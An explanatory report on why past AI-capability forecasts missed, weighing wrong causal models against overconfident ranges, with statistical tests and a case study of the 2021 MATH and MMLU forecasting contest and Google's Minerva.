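# Why past forecasts of AI capability missed: wrong models or overconfidence

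## What a missed AI forecast is, and the two explanations for it

In a 2021 forecasting contest, paid forecasters expected the best AI system to score 12.7% on a mathematics test by the end of June 2022. The actual best score was 50.3%, according to *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) by Jacob Steinhardt, the machine-learning professor whose research group ran the contest.

Researchers, professional forecasters and prediction platforms have made many forecasts of AI capability, and enough have come due that people can compare them with what happened. Many missed, some by expecting too little of AI and some by expecting too much. One common explanation is that the forecasters had a wrong picture of what makes AI systems improve. The other is that their picture was reasonable but they trusted it too much.

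### How forecasters state a forecast, and how it resolves

A benchmark is a set of problems that can be graded objectively, so people can use it to compare AI systems with each other or over time. The 2021 contest used a benchmark named MATH, whose problems come from contests for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States, according to Ajeya Cotra's *Language models surprised us* (2023). Benchmarks give forecasters something definite to predict. But *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the records that forecasters rely on, found that new versions of a benchmark did not always keep the old scale and that testing procedures changed over time. A score can therefore change a little even when the systems' abilities do not.

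A single predicted score doesn't show how sure the forecaster is, so a fuller forecast assigns probabilities to all the possible scores. Its median is the score that the forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to land above or below. A credible interval is a range that the forecaster thinks will contain the result with a stated probability. For example, a forecaster whose 80% credible interval runs from 8% to 25% thinks there is an 80% chance that the score will fall in that range.

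Other questions ask when something will happen. A forecaster may answer with a probability by a date, such as a 30% chance by the end of 2027, or with a median date, which the forecaster thinks is about as likely to be "too early as too late" (Asterisk, *Through a Glass Darkly*).

A question is resolved when the actual result settles it, under rules that set the test, the eligible systems and the deadline. These rules can matter a great deal. The 50.3% result on MATH came out within a day of the deadline, and Steinhardt remarked on how much difference that day had made.

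### Scoring a forecaster

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. For ranges, the equivalent measure is coverage, the share of credible intervals that contain the result. About eight out of ten 80% intervals should do so. People's intervals usually contain the result much less often than they should. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, cite earlier work in which 90% intervals contained the truth as little as half the time. A single miss is weak evidence of a bad range, since even perfectly calibrated 80% intervals miss one time in five, and statistical tests need more data to distinguish a bad range from bad luck.

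For yes-or-no questions the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens, 30% to one that does not, and 10% to one that happens. The gaps are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and the score is

(0.04 + 0.09 + 0.81) / 3 = 0.31.

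Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Our forecaster leaned the right way on two of the three questions but still did worse, because squaring the errors penalizes a confident miss heavily. If the last answer had been 30% instead of 10%, the score would have dropped to 0.21, even though the forecaster knew no more about the subject.

A forecaster can know something useful and still score badly. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), an AI model estimated its own chance of settling each of 87 open problems in geometric analysis. Its average estimate was 62%, but it solved only nine, or about 10%, and its Brier score was 0.351. Although it was far too confident about all of the problems, it had some idea of which were easier for it. It solved 5% of the problems to which it gave a 50–59% chance and three of the eight to which it gave an 80–89% chance,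 though it failed on the only problem it rated at 90%.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that forecasters who are well calibrated on short-term, clearly specified questions may be poorly calibrated on distant, vague ones. This is one reason to study forecasts that resolve clearly before discussing the larger predictions.

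### What a causal model is, and how it can fail

A forecast of AI usually rests on a causal model, which is the forecaster's account of what drives progress and how strongly. The model can be a set of equations, but it doesn't have to be. Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003) point out in *Defining Uncertainty*, a paper on models in policy analysis, that a model can be as simple as a diagram of boxes and lines, where the lines stand for anything from established facts to beliefs.

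In a simple model of AI progress, money buys computation, computation and better algorithms together raise capability, and capability raises test scores. Forecasters often combine computation and algorithms into effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If computation triples in a year and better algorithms make each unit of it 1.5 times as effective, effective compute grows by a factor of 4.5.

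David Draper's *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (1995) divides any such model into its structure (which quantities are related, and in what form) and its parameters (the numbers in that structure), either of which can be wrong while the other is right.

A forecasting model has the wrong structure if it leaves out a driver that mattered or links the drivers incorrectly. The chain above, for example, omits the gain from letting a system reason at length before it answers. If that gain is large, test scores will rise faster than the chain implies, even if the forecaster has estimated spending carefully.

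A wrong parameter is an incorrect number in a model whose structure is correct. Suppose better algorithms make the same amount of computation 2.5 times as effective each year, but the forecaster assumed 1.5 times. The error compounds, so after four years the estimate of effective compute is nearly eight times too low.

Overconfidence is giving a range too narrow for what the forecaster knew. In *Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy distinguish three meanings of the word. The one that matters here is overprecision, which is excessive certainty about the accuracy of one's beliefs. A forecaster can be overprecise without being optimistic. Someone who is quite sure that AI will barely improve is as overprecise as someone who is quite sure that it will transform the economy within months.

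Forecasts can also have elicitation faults, which are errors that come from how the forecast was collected, such as a confusing question, an outdated starting figure, or a form that limits the answer. Hypermind, the platform for the 2021 contest, capped the spread that forecasters could enter on some questions, so a few ranges may have been narrower than the forecasters wanted.

The distinction between structure and parameters is not sharp. A missing driver can be described as one whose strength the forecaster set to zero, and Draper concedes that the same model can often be divided into structure and parameters in more than one way. In practice it helps to ask whether the forecaster considered the driver at all, because someone who considered it and picked a bad number has a parameter problem.

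### The case for each explanation

Those who blame the causal model can point to the direction of the errors. If forecasters had the drivers right and centred their ranges well but drew them too narrow, results should fall above and below the ranges about equally often. If results repeatedly land above the range, which is what bias means here, the forecasters probably left out or underrated something that was driving progress. The written reasons that accompany some forecasts can also help show whether the model was wrong. If a forecaster expects scores to stay low because spending cannot keep rising, anyone can later check whether spending kept rising.

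Those who blame overconfidence can reply that the central estimate was often sensible at the time. Progress on a benchmark may come in jumps, and Cotra notes that a single paper produced the jump on MATH. Hardly anyone could have predicted when that paper would appear, but forecasters could have known that such papers do appear and widened their ranges to allow for one.

There is also good evidence that people draw their ranges too narrow even when no theory of technology is involved. In one experiment, Soll and colleagues asked about commuting times, incomes, house prices and other facts about American cities, each divided into five bands. Some participants estimated what share of people fell in the most common band, whichever it was. Their average answer was 42.4%, close to the true figure of 41.0%. Others picked the band they thought was most common and then estimated the chance that a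 randomly chosen person was in it. Their answers should have been lower, because they might have picked the wrong band, but they averaged almost the same, 41.0%. The true share in the bands they picked was only 28.0%.

The participants, then, had a fair idea of how much people vary, but they mostly failed to lower their numbers to allow for the chance that they were mistaken. Those who said they were "not at all confident" in their choice of band did lower their numbers, and were well calibrated. AI forecasters probably make the same error, although a result about commuting times can't show how much of any particular AI miss it explains.

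### Why the two explanations overlap

So far this sounds like a question that evidence could settle case by case. The trouble is that a careful forecaster knows that the causal model may be wrong, and ought to allow for it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out the arithmetic for estimates of catastrophic risk, and it works equally well here. Let X be a surprising result and A the proposition that the argument behind the forecast is sound. Then

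P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a forecaster's causal model gives a 1% chance of a score above 40%. The forecaster is 80% sure that the model is sound and thinks the chance of such a score is 15% if it isn't. The forecaster should then report a probability of 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2, or 3.8%. That is almost four times the model's figure, and 3 of the 3.8 percentage points come from the possibility that the model is wrong. The blog post *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* makes the same point with an imaginary election model that gives the incumbent a chance of more than 999,999,999 in a billion. Nobody should be that sure the incumbent will win, because the chance that the model is wrong is greater than one in a billion.

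A forecaster who had properly allowed for the chance that their model was wrong would have given a wider range. Almost any surprise can therefore be classed as overconfidence, even one that began with a factor missing from the model.

Draper's main example shows how one miss can fit both descriptions. In 1980 a working group of 43 economists and energy experts ran ten leading models of the oil price under twelve scenarios, and treated one scenario as the plausible middle case. For that case, the ten models' average forecast for 1986 was about $39, with 90% limits of roughly $27 and $51. The actual price was about $13. One could say that the models, run on the middle scenario, misrepresented the oil market. But one of the other eleven scenarios looked rather like what happened, so anyone who relied on the middle case alone could also be called overconfident, because they gave no weight to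 a possibility the group had already considered.

Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model, a well-known AI forecast, centred its estimate for the arrival of human-level AI on the 2050s, which now looks far too late. Both explanations have also been offered for this miss, and both can be true. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the error mainly to one parameter, the yearly gain from better algorithms. It also quotes Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research, who had earlier called the model overconfident because it used single fixed values for such quantities.

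But if every miss can be put down to overconfidence, then overconfidence explains very little. In hindsight, some wider range would always have included the outcome, and a forecast of "somewhere between 0% and 100%" is always right but useless. Forecasters also can't allow for every way of being wrong. Draper calculates that even for ten yes-or-no observations, the set of all possible models has more than 1,000 dimensions, far too many to pick out the right model from the data. Ord and colleagues add that no argument can fully account for the possibility that it is itself flawed, since that would need a further argument. A charge of overconfidence therefore needs a standard, and the fairest one is what the forecaster knew or could easily have known. By that standard, a forecaster who ignores a scenario in their own report is overconfident, but one who fails to foresee an invention that nobody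 had proposed may not be.

The distinction still matters because the repairs differ. *Bias, Information, Noise*, an analysis of four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, distinguishes reducing bias and random error from extracting more information, and a forecaster who needs one of these improvements may gain little from the other. A symmetrical interval around the 12.7% forecast would have had to extend below zero to reach 50.3%, and if a missing driver caused the error, the next year's estimate would have been too low as well. In that case, the forecaster needs to find the driver. A forecaster with a bad growth rate needs better data on that rate. One with a sound model but narrow ranges should widen the ranges and keep the model, since rebuilding it around one unlucky result could make it worse. If the form capped the spread, the forecaster may have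 nothing to correct.

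## Tests that separate a wrong model from a range that is too narrow

A forecaster needs to know whether a miss came from a wrong model or a range that was too narrow, because the two need different fixes. Five tests can help. The first four compare the forecast with what happened, and the fifth works before anyone knows the result.

### The pattern of errors

A miss of 10 points is serious for a forecaster who allowed 3 points either way and unremarkable for one who allowed 20. The z-score therefore measures each miss against the range the forecaster gave:

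z = (result − median) / stated spread.

The stated spread is the standard deviation of the forecaster's distribution. For a normal distribution, it equals half the width of the 80% interval divided by 1.28. Suppose a forecaster expects a score of 40%, with an 80% interval from 30% to 50%, and the result is 55%. The stated spread is 10/1.28, or 7.8 points. The forecast missed by 15 points, so z is 15/7.8, or 1.9.

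Over many questions, a well-calibrated forecaster's z-scores have a mean near zero and a standard deviation near one. A mean far from zero is a sign of bias. A standard deviation well above one is a sign of overconfidence. Here are two invented forecasters, with six questions each:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
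| Ben | 2.4 | −1.9 | 0.3 | −2.6 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

An 80% interval contains the result when z lies between −1.28 and 1.28, so Ana's intervals and Ben's each contained two of the six results. Coverage alone therefore doesn't distinguish their problems. Ana's results were all above her medians by similar amounts, and raising every median by 1.5 spreads would have brought all six inside her intervals. Ben's errors cancel out, so moving his medians would not have helped, but doubling his spreads would have brought five results inside his.

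Draper recommends such checks and says that few people outside weather forecasting do them. One early example, *Statistics of past errors as source of safety factors for current models*, compared stated with actual errors in repeated measurements of physical quantities, national population projections and projections for the US energy sector. It describes the chance of a large miss with an exponential curve, which falls much more slowly than a bell curve. With a slope of one, the exponential curve puts about 5% of results more than three stated standard deviations from the median, compared with about 0.3% under a bell curve. The paper proposes multiplying today's stated uncertainty by a safety factor taken from past errors in similar fields.

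Ben's pattern could also come from conditional bias, meaning a bias whose direction depends on the circumstances. Weather forecasters run a model many times and count how often the actual weather falls at each rank among the runs. If it falls at the extremes too often, they usually conclude that the runs were too alike, but *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) points out that conditional bias can produce the same pattern. Ben may expect too little progress in mathematics and too much in robotics. His pooled z-scores would then average zero and make him look overconfident, although he has two opposite biases. Splitting the questions by subject would reveal this if he had answered enough of them.

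The test also doesn't identify the cause of a bias. Ana may have left out a driver, used a growth rate that was too low, or started from an outdated score. Any of these errors would push the actual results above her medians.

### Replaying the forecast with the true inputs

A good model gives a bad answer if its inputs are wrong. In a replay, one runs the old model with the true inputs and measures the remaining error. If the error disappears, the inputs caused it; otherwise, something inside the model was wrong.

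Climate science offers the best precedent for these tests. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) checked 17 projections of global temperature from 1970 onwards. The main input to a climate model is forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other outside influences. Forcing depends on future emissions, which climate scientists can't be expected to predict. The model then uses physics to calculate how much warming the forcing would cause.

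Hausfather and colleagues did not rerun the old models. They took a shortcut and compared the amount of warming per unit of forcing in each projection with the amount in the real world:

implied warming from doubled CO2 = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing),

where 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. On temperature alone, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. After the correction for forcing, 14 were.

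The best-known case is the 1988 projection by James Hansen's group at NASA. Its middle scenario overestimated later warming by about 54%. But forcing in that scenario rose 27% faster than it did in reality, mostly because the group expected too much methane and too many halocarbons. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves roughly 21% too much warming per unit of forcing, which is small enough to be consistent with observations. A 1971 projection by Rasool and Schneider showed too little warming, even after the same correction for forcing, because its model had what this report calls a wrong parameter: it responded unusually weakly to forcing.

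A replay can also expose a bad model behind a good forecast, which a review of only the missed forecasts would not find. Several models from the early 1970s left out the time the deep ocean takes to absorb heat, so they produced too much warming per unit of forcing. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. The two errors cancelled, so the temperature projections were about right. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection scored 0.91 out of 1 on temperature, but only 0.41 once Hausfather and colleagues allowed for forcing.

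The shortcut fails when the assumed inputs differ too much from the real ones. Hansen's low-emissions scenario held forcing roughly constant after 2000. It used the same physics as the other two scenarios but was the only one to fail the corrected test, probably because the climate keeps warming for a while after forcing levels off.

The diagnosis can also depend on when the forecasts are evaluated. Huntington (1994), in *Oil Price Forecasting in the 1980s*, traced the sources of error in oil forecasts made in 1980. Up to 1986, most of the error came from assumptions about economic growth and about oil supply outside OPEC, so an analyst evaluating the forecasts that year would have blamed mainly these inputs. After 1986, a wrong account of how demand adjusts to price also became a serious problem.

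For AI, a replay requires a written model and measured inputs. The biological anchors forecast of 2020 has a written model, and a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a partial replay of it. In that replay, the figures for spending and hardware prices held up well, but the one for algorithmic progress did not. However, forecasters sometimes adjust their inputs until the answer looks reasonable. If they did so here, a better figure for one input might only have led them to change another, and the replay would make a single input look responsible for an error that came from their prior belief about the answer.

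A replay also doesn't show whether a forecaster was overconfident, because someone who gets an input wrong may still have been too sure of it. Hansen's group at least allowed for some uncertainty by publishing three scenarios.

### Reading the rationales

A rationale, the written reasoning behind a number, can show whether the forecaster considered a driver at all, and so whether the model's structure or one of its parameters was wrong. It can also show overconfidence. If a forecaster writes that letting AI systems reason at length could add two to thirty points to a score, but gives a final range that allows for a gain of only five, they knew of the uncertainty and left most of it out.

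The group's summary report on the 1980 oil forecasts warned readers not to treat its middle case as a forecast. But Draper also quotes its conclusion that most of the uncertainty about prices was about "how rapidly they will rise", not whether they would. That conclusion shows that the group had largely dismissed a fall in prices, and the price then fell to about $13.

Rationales also help establish which number to grade. Hansen's 1988 paper said that the emissions in its high-emissions scenario "must eventually be on the high side of reality" and called the middle scenario perhaps the most plausible, but critics have still attacked the high-emissions scenario for projecting too much warming.

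Written reasons are weaker evidence of how a forecaster reached a number. People may choose a figure by instinct and then look for arguments, and turning a vague hunch into a probability adds its own error. The median of a hundred people's forecasts has no single rationale. A reader who knows the result can also find a seemingly fatal mistake in almost any rationale, so it would be fairer to have someone who does not know the result classify the reasons first.

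### Comparing the forecast with the trend

One test is to compare the forecast with a trend extrapolation, which continues the past rate of change. Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 20%, then 30%, then 40% in successive years, and a forecaster predicted 43% for the next year. If the result is 50%, a straight line would have been exactly right. The forecaster had some reason to expect a slowdown, and that reason was wrong, which points to an error in the causal model. If the result is 70%, the straight line would also have missed badly, because something happened that past scores did not reveal. That mistake is more forgivable, though a wide range might still have covered the result.

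A causal model can also do better than extending the trend. Hausfather and colleagues scored each climate projection against a baseline of no change, where 1 means perfect agreement and anything below 0 is worse than the baseline. The average score was 0.69. They found the 1970s models particularly impressive because scientists at the time thought the world had been cooling for decades. Extending that trend would have predicted further cooling, but the world warmed.

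This test is limited because past data rarely fit only one trend. Draper's second example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986. Engineers had data on the rubber seals in the booster joints from 23 earlier flights, the coldest at 53°F, and the forecast for the launch was 31°F. Draper fitted six statistical models to the data from those flights. The data nearly ruled out the one that assumed temperature had no effect. The other five fitted the data well, but their average estimates of the chance of seal erosion at 31°F ranged from 54% to 97%.

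METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. People often extend these measurements as an exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) instead fits an S-shaped curve, which rises similarly at first and then levels off. The paper presents this curve as a plausible alternative, not as proof of a plateau, and acknowledges that it could compare the two curves only on the data used to fit them. The curves diverge later, so only later measurements can show which is better. Anyone who uses the trend as a standard should choose the curve before looking at the result, because afterwards it is too easy to find one that would have worked.

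### Disagreement before the result

If two people's 90% intervals do not overlap, at least one will miss the result. For a larger group, we can calculate the highest possible coverage, which is the share of intervals that contain the result. Suppose ten people forecast a benchmark score, and six give a 90% interval of 10–30% while four give 45–70%. No result can fall inside more than six of the ten intervals, so coverage cannot exceed 60%.

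A low ceiling on one question may just be an unlucky split. But if the ceiling averages 60% over many questions, we can tell before the results are in that the group as a whole is overconfident.

The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini ran a survey that allows this test. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), Carlini asked readers for forecasts because many people hold very confident opinions about where AI is going and would have been equally confident five years earlier. In a 2025 analysis of the answers, Carlini argued that where readers' 90% intervals did not overlap, many readers had to be wrong.

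Comparing forecasts with one another is especially useful for distant predictions. Sarma and colleagues note that no forecast of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, has ever come true, so nobody can check those forecasts for accuracy. Disagreement among them is visible now, though it doesn't show which side is wrong. Agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, because ten people who share the same faulty model may give ten nearly identical intervals and all miss.

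### What a forecaster leaves out by trusting one model

When forecasters disagree this sharply, they are often using different models. One person can also take several models seriously at once, and the law of total variance shows how wide that person's range should then be. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. If Y is the result and M is the model that turns out to be right, then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|M)] + Var(E[Y|M]).

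The first term is the uncertainty that would remain if the forecaster knew which model was right, averaged over the models. The second term measures how far apart the models' central predictions are.

Suppose one model predicts that progress on a benchmark will slow, giving a score of 30%, while another predicts that it will continue, giving 60%. Each prediction has a standard deviation of 5 points, and the forecaster finds the two models equally credible. The variance within each model is 5², or 25. Each prediction lies 15 points from the overall average of 45%, so the variance between the models is 15², or 225. The total variance is 250, and the standard deviation is about 16 points.

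If the forecaster judges the slowdown model better argued and uses it alone, the stated spread falls to 5 points. A score of 60% then gives a z of 6, although z would have been about 1 with both models included. Overconfidence in one reasonable model means dropping the second term. The chosen model and its own range may both be reasonable, but the forecaster is wrong to ignore the other model.

Draper applied this idea to the oil forecasts. With all twelve scenarios and ten models included, the variance for the 1986 price was 895, which gives a standard deviation of about $30. Differences between scenarios contributed 354 of the variance, differences between models within a scenario 363, and uncertainty within each model 178. Draper had to assume the last figure because the working group had never estimated it. Readers who relied on the middle scenario saw only the disagreement among models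 for that scenario. Their range of $27 to $51 implies a standard deviation of about $7, and the actual price was about 3.6 standard deviations below the forecast.

With a median of $39, z is only −0.9, which understates how unlikely the result was. Draper's distribution had a long tail of very high prices, which inflated the standard deviation. Its 1st percentile was about $14, so even the full calculation made $13 unlikely. For a lopsided distribution, the percentage of the distribution below the result is a safer measure than z.

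The formula also covers only models that somebody has thought of. Draper considers setting aside some probability for "other", but sees no principled way to decide how much, or where to put it.

Some people allow for very different futures without writing any equations. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) would not be surprised if language models surpassed human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years. Carlini also would not be surprised if they only became cheaper and somewhat better. A forecaster who chose one of these futures and put a modest range around it would sound better informed but would leave out most of the uncertainty.

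### Bias, information and noise

In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers present a statistical model of the pattern of errors. It divides a forecaster's performance into the three parts of the title, which they illustrate with an example in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads.

With no clues, the right probability for two heads in two fair tosses is 0.25, and the expected Brier score is 0.19. A forecaster who sees the first toss can answer 0 after tails and 0.5 after heads, and this information lowers the score to 0.125. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time answers 0.36, and this bias raises the score to 0.20. A third forecaster mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one and also answers 0 or 0.5. These answers average 0.25, as they should, but they vary independently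 of the outcome, and this noise raises the score to 0.25.

For real events, the model imagines a total of all the relevant signals, Z*, and the event happens if the total is above zero. The forecaster works from an imperfect version of it, Z. Then

bias = E[Z] − E[Z*],

information = Cov(Z, Z*),

noise = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z*).

The covariance, Cov, measures how closely the forecaster's version follows the real one.

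The model was applied to a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Removing all noise would have cut Brier scores by roughly half, while removing bias or supplying full information would each have cut them by about a quarter. The organisers designed training to reduce bias, but it worked almost entirely by reducing noise.

"Bias" has the same meaning in their model as it does here, but they count overconfidence as noise. Random error pushes probabilities away from the base rate and towards 0 or 1, so a noisy forecaster looks too sure. They also admit that their noise term may include systematic effects the model leaves out, which is the same problem as Ben's two opposite biases.

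It helps to assess how informative estimates are separately from whether they are overconfident. The AI model in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* was overconfident, but for a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, there was about a 71% chance that it had rated the solved one higher. Someone choosing which problems to give it could therefore have used its ranking.

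Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while more complex methods such as prediction markets also reduce bias and extract more information. So when the average of a large group misses by a wide margin, the cause is more likely to be a belief that most of the group shared than individual noise.

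### Why a few misses prove little

*Bias, Information, Noise* says that separating bias from noise in a single event is difficult and "arguably impossible". Its comparisons used between 87 and 191 questions. Most AI forecasting exercises have far fewer, and the questions tend to resolve together. For example, a stronger AI system may raise the scores on four benchmarks in the same month.

If every pair of errors has a correlation of r, then n questions carry about as much evidence about a forecaster's average error as

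n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. The formula comes from the variance of an average. For independent errors, that variance shrinks in proportion to n. Correlation multiplies it by 1 + (n − 1)r, because errors that move together do not cancel.

With r = 0.7, four questions count as 4/3.1, or about 1.3, independent questions. Adding more of the same kind barely helps, since even a thousand would count as just over 1.4. With r = 0.1, the four would count as about 3.1. The geopolitical tournament was closer to the second case, with an average correlation of 0.12 between forecasters' answers to different questions. Its topics ranged from the Syrian civil war to Arctic sea ice.

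Suppose a forecaster's 80% intervals miss on all four of a year's AI benchmarks. If the questions were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would have only a 0.16% chance of missing all four, so the result would be strong evidence of poor calibration. If the four always rose and fell together, the chance would be 20%, the same as for a single miss. All four misses would also fall on the same side, so one surprise can produce a one-sided pattern without any lasting bias. *Rank Histograms and Correlations* (2010), which uses temperature and wind forecasts for 90 American stations, shows that correlation over time also distorts weather forecasters' version of the test.

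Forecasts from different years are more informative than extra questions from one year. If results exceed the forecast range in 2022, 2023 and 2025, even after forecasters have seen the earlier misses, a single lucky breakthrough is no longer a good explanation.

### A patchy record of progress

All the tests except disagreement depend on good measurements of what AI systems could do and what went into them, though reading rationales depends on these only in part. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* audited the public evidence available up to August 2026 for a selection of 62 AI systems. It found training computation for 43 of them and METR time horizons for 26, but both for only seven. Which figure was missing depended largely on whether the system was open or closed. Training computation was missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, whose developers do not release the underlying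 model, including every closed system from 2026. None of the 35 openly released systems had a time horizon.

An old claim about how computation raises time horizons is hard to test because only seven systems are available, all from a short period. Even if they fit a line closely, the fit could not separate the effect of computation from that of better algorithms or longer reasoning.

Most of the evidence also comes from METR's programme, which produced 52 of the 71 measurements that the audit counted as substantive. The record includes 16 sources, but their contributions are so unequal that they are equivalent to only 1.85 sources of equal size. As with correlated questions, measurements that share tasks and methods can share errors.

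Even METR's own scale shifted between versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its test. For seven systems measured on both, a doubling of the time horizon on version 1.0 corresponded on average to a factor of about 2.3 on version 1.1. A forecaster who predicted a doubling on version 1.0 could therefore appear to have underestimated progress if the result came from version 1.1. Seven systems are too few to measure such a shift well, and the audit estimates that it would take about 31 to detect a 10% change in the relationship. AI companies may have much fuller records of their own systems, but outside forecasters cannot use them.

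## Forecasts of the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, 2021 to 2023

Steinhardt's 2021 contest is a good first case for these tests because the forecasters gave full probability distributions, the results are public, and a second round a year later shows what people learned from the first.

Hypermind, which pays people for accurate probabilities, took entries from August to the end of September 2021. Entrants forecast the best score any eligible AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Hypermind offered $5,000 in prizes per benchmark across the four years, which came to about $20 per person per question with 60 to 70 entrants.

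Two of the benchmarks tested language models: MATH, and MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which uses multiple-choice questions from school, college and professional exams. The other two were about vision. Something Something v2 tests video recognition, and the contest's version of CIFAR-10 tests robustness, meaning how well a system classifies images that someone has altered to fool it. The first forecasts came due in June 2022:

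| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Difference (points) | Where the result fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | Above the 90% interval |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | Above the 90% interval |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Towards the upper end, but inside |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Towards the lower end, but inside |

A forecaster with well-calibrated 90% intervals would miss two or more of four independent questions about 5% of the time, and more often if the results tend to move together, as those of the two language benchmarks probably do. The number of misses is therefore only moderate evidence against the crowd. The size of the MATH miss is much stronger evidence, because the forecasters thought any score above 20% extremely unlikely, as Ajeya Cotra notes. The errors also differed by subject, so raising every forecast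 would have improved the language forecasts but worsened the robustness forecast.

The crowd forecast that AI would score 21% on MATH in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so the 2022 result came about three years early. Steinhardt wrote in 2021 that the 52% forecast surprised him, and that he wasn't sure his own range would have reached 50%. At least one person told his group that MATH was a pointless benchmark because AI systems were so far from solving it.

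### How Minerva reached 50%

The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google language model described in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022). Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues started with three sizes of PaLM, Google's general-purpose language model, and trained each one further on scientific papers and on web pages containing mathematics. They kept the formulas, which earlier collections of web text had often lost.

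Minerva wrote out a solution step by step before giving an answer. The largest version also attempted each problem 64 times and submitted its most common answer. Voting helps because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, so wrong attempts are usually spread across different answers while correct ones agree.

Lewkowycz and colleagues reported MATH scores at each stage:

| Parameters | PaLM | With mathematical training | With voting as well |
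|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

For the largest model, mathematical training added 24.8 points and voting another 16.7. Increasing model size from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters added 7 points without the mathematical training and 19 points with it. Even the smallest Minerva, without voting, beat the crowd's forecast of 12.7%. The table doesn't isolate the effect of step-by-step reasoning, because all the Minerva models used it. Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022) puts the gain from such reasoning at roughly 5 to 25 points on other tasks, and higher on one easy mathematics test.

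In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Accuracy rose from 5.4% at 0.1 billion parameters to 6.9% at 1.5 billion, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase. A rough forecast based on size alone would therefore require about 26 more tenfold increases to reach 40%. This agrees with the paper's revised version of November 2021, which gives a figure of around 10^35 parameters, far more than anyone could build.

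A 540-billion-parameter model is 360 times the size of the largest GPT-2. The same line gives it

6.9 + 1.3 × log10(360) = 10.2%.

PaLM scored 8.8%. The comparison is loose because the GPT-2 models had been trained on mathematics exercises and PaLM had not. Still, the trend in size held up fairly well, and 12.7% would have been a sensible forecast if only size had changed. But Google also made other changes, which the trend did not account for.

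### What the forecasters could have known

Evidence that mathematical training helped was available in 2021. Hendrycks and colleagues had built a large collection of exercises with worked solutions, and training on it made a model with 0.1 billion parameters perform about as well as one 130 times larger. Forecasters could have asked how well a very large model would do if a company trained it on a lot of mathematics. Such a model later scored 33.6% on MATH, already well above what the crowd had thought possible. It was less clear beforehand that any company would pay for such a model within nine months.

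Step-by-step reasoning was harder to foresee, because accuracy fell when Hendrycks and colleagues had models write out a solution before answering. Researchers got the method working well on large models only after the contest had closed, and Steinhardt dates its serious use to PaLM, in April 2022. Choosing the most common answer among several written solutions also came from a 2022 paper, although people working on code generation had already tried generating many answers and filtering them.

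Hendrycks and colleagues warned that large gains on MATH would need "new algorithmic advancements". That could be a reason to expect slow progress, or to expect a jump as soon as somebody found the right method. Forecasters seem to have taken it the first way, but this is partly a guess, because few rationales exist. They were competing for a fixed prize pool, which discouraged them from sharing their reasoning.

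Human scores may also have misled people. A computer science PhD student who disliked mathematics got 40% on a sample of MATH problems, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%, which made 50% sound like a distant goal. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Cotra's post, looked through the problems and thought that many, perhaps most, needed only routine calculation. The participants had an hour to solve 20 problems by hand, so their scores may reflect time pressure more than difficulty.

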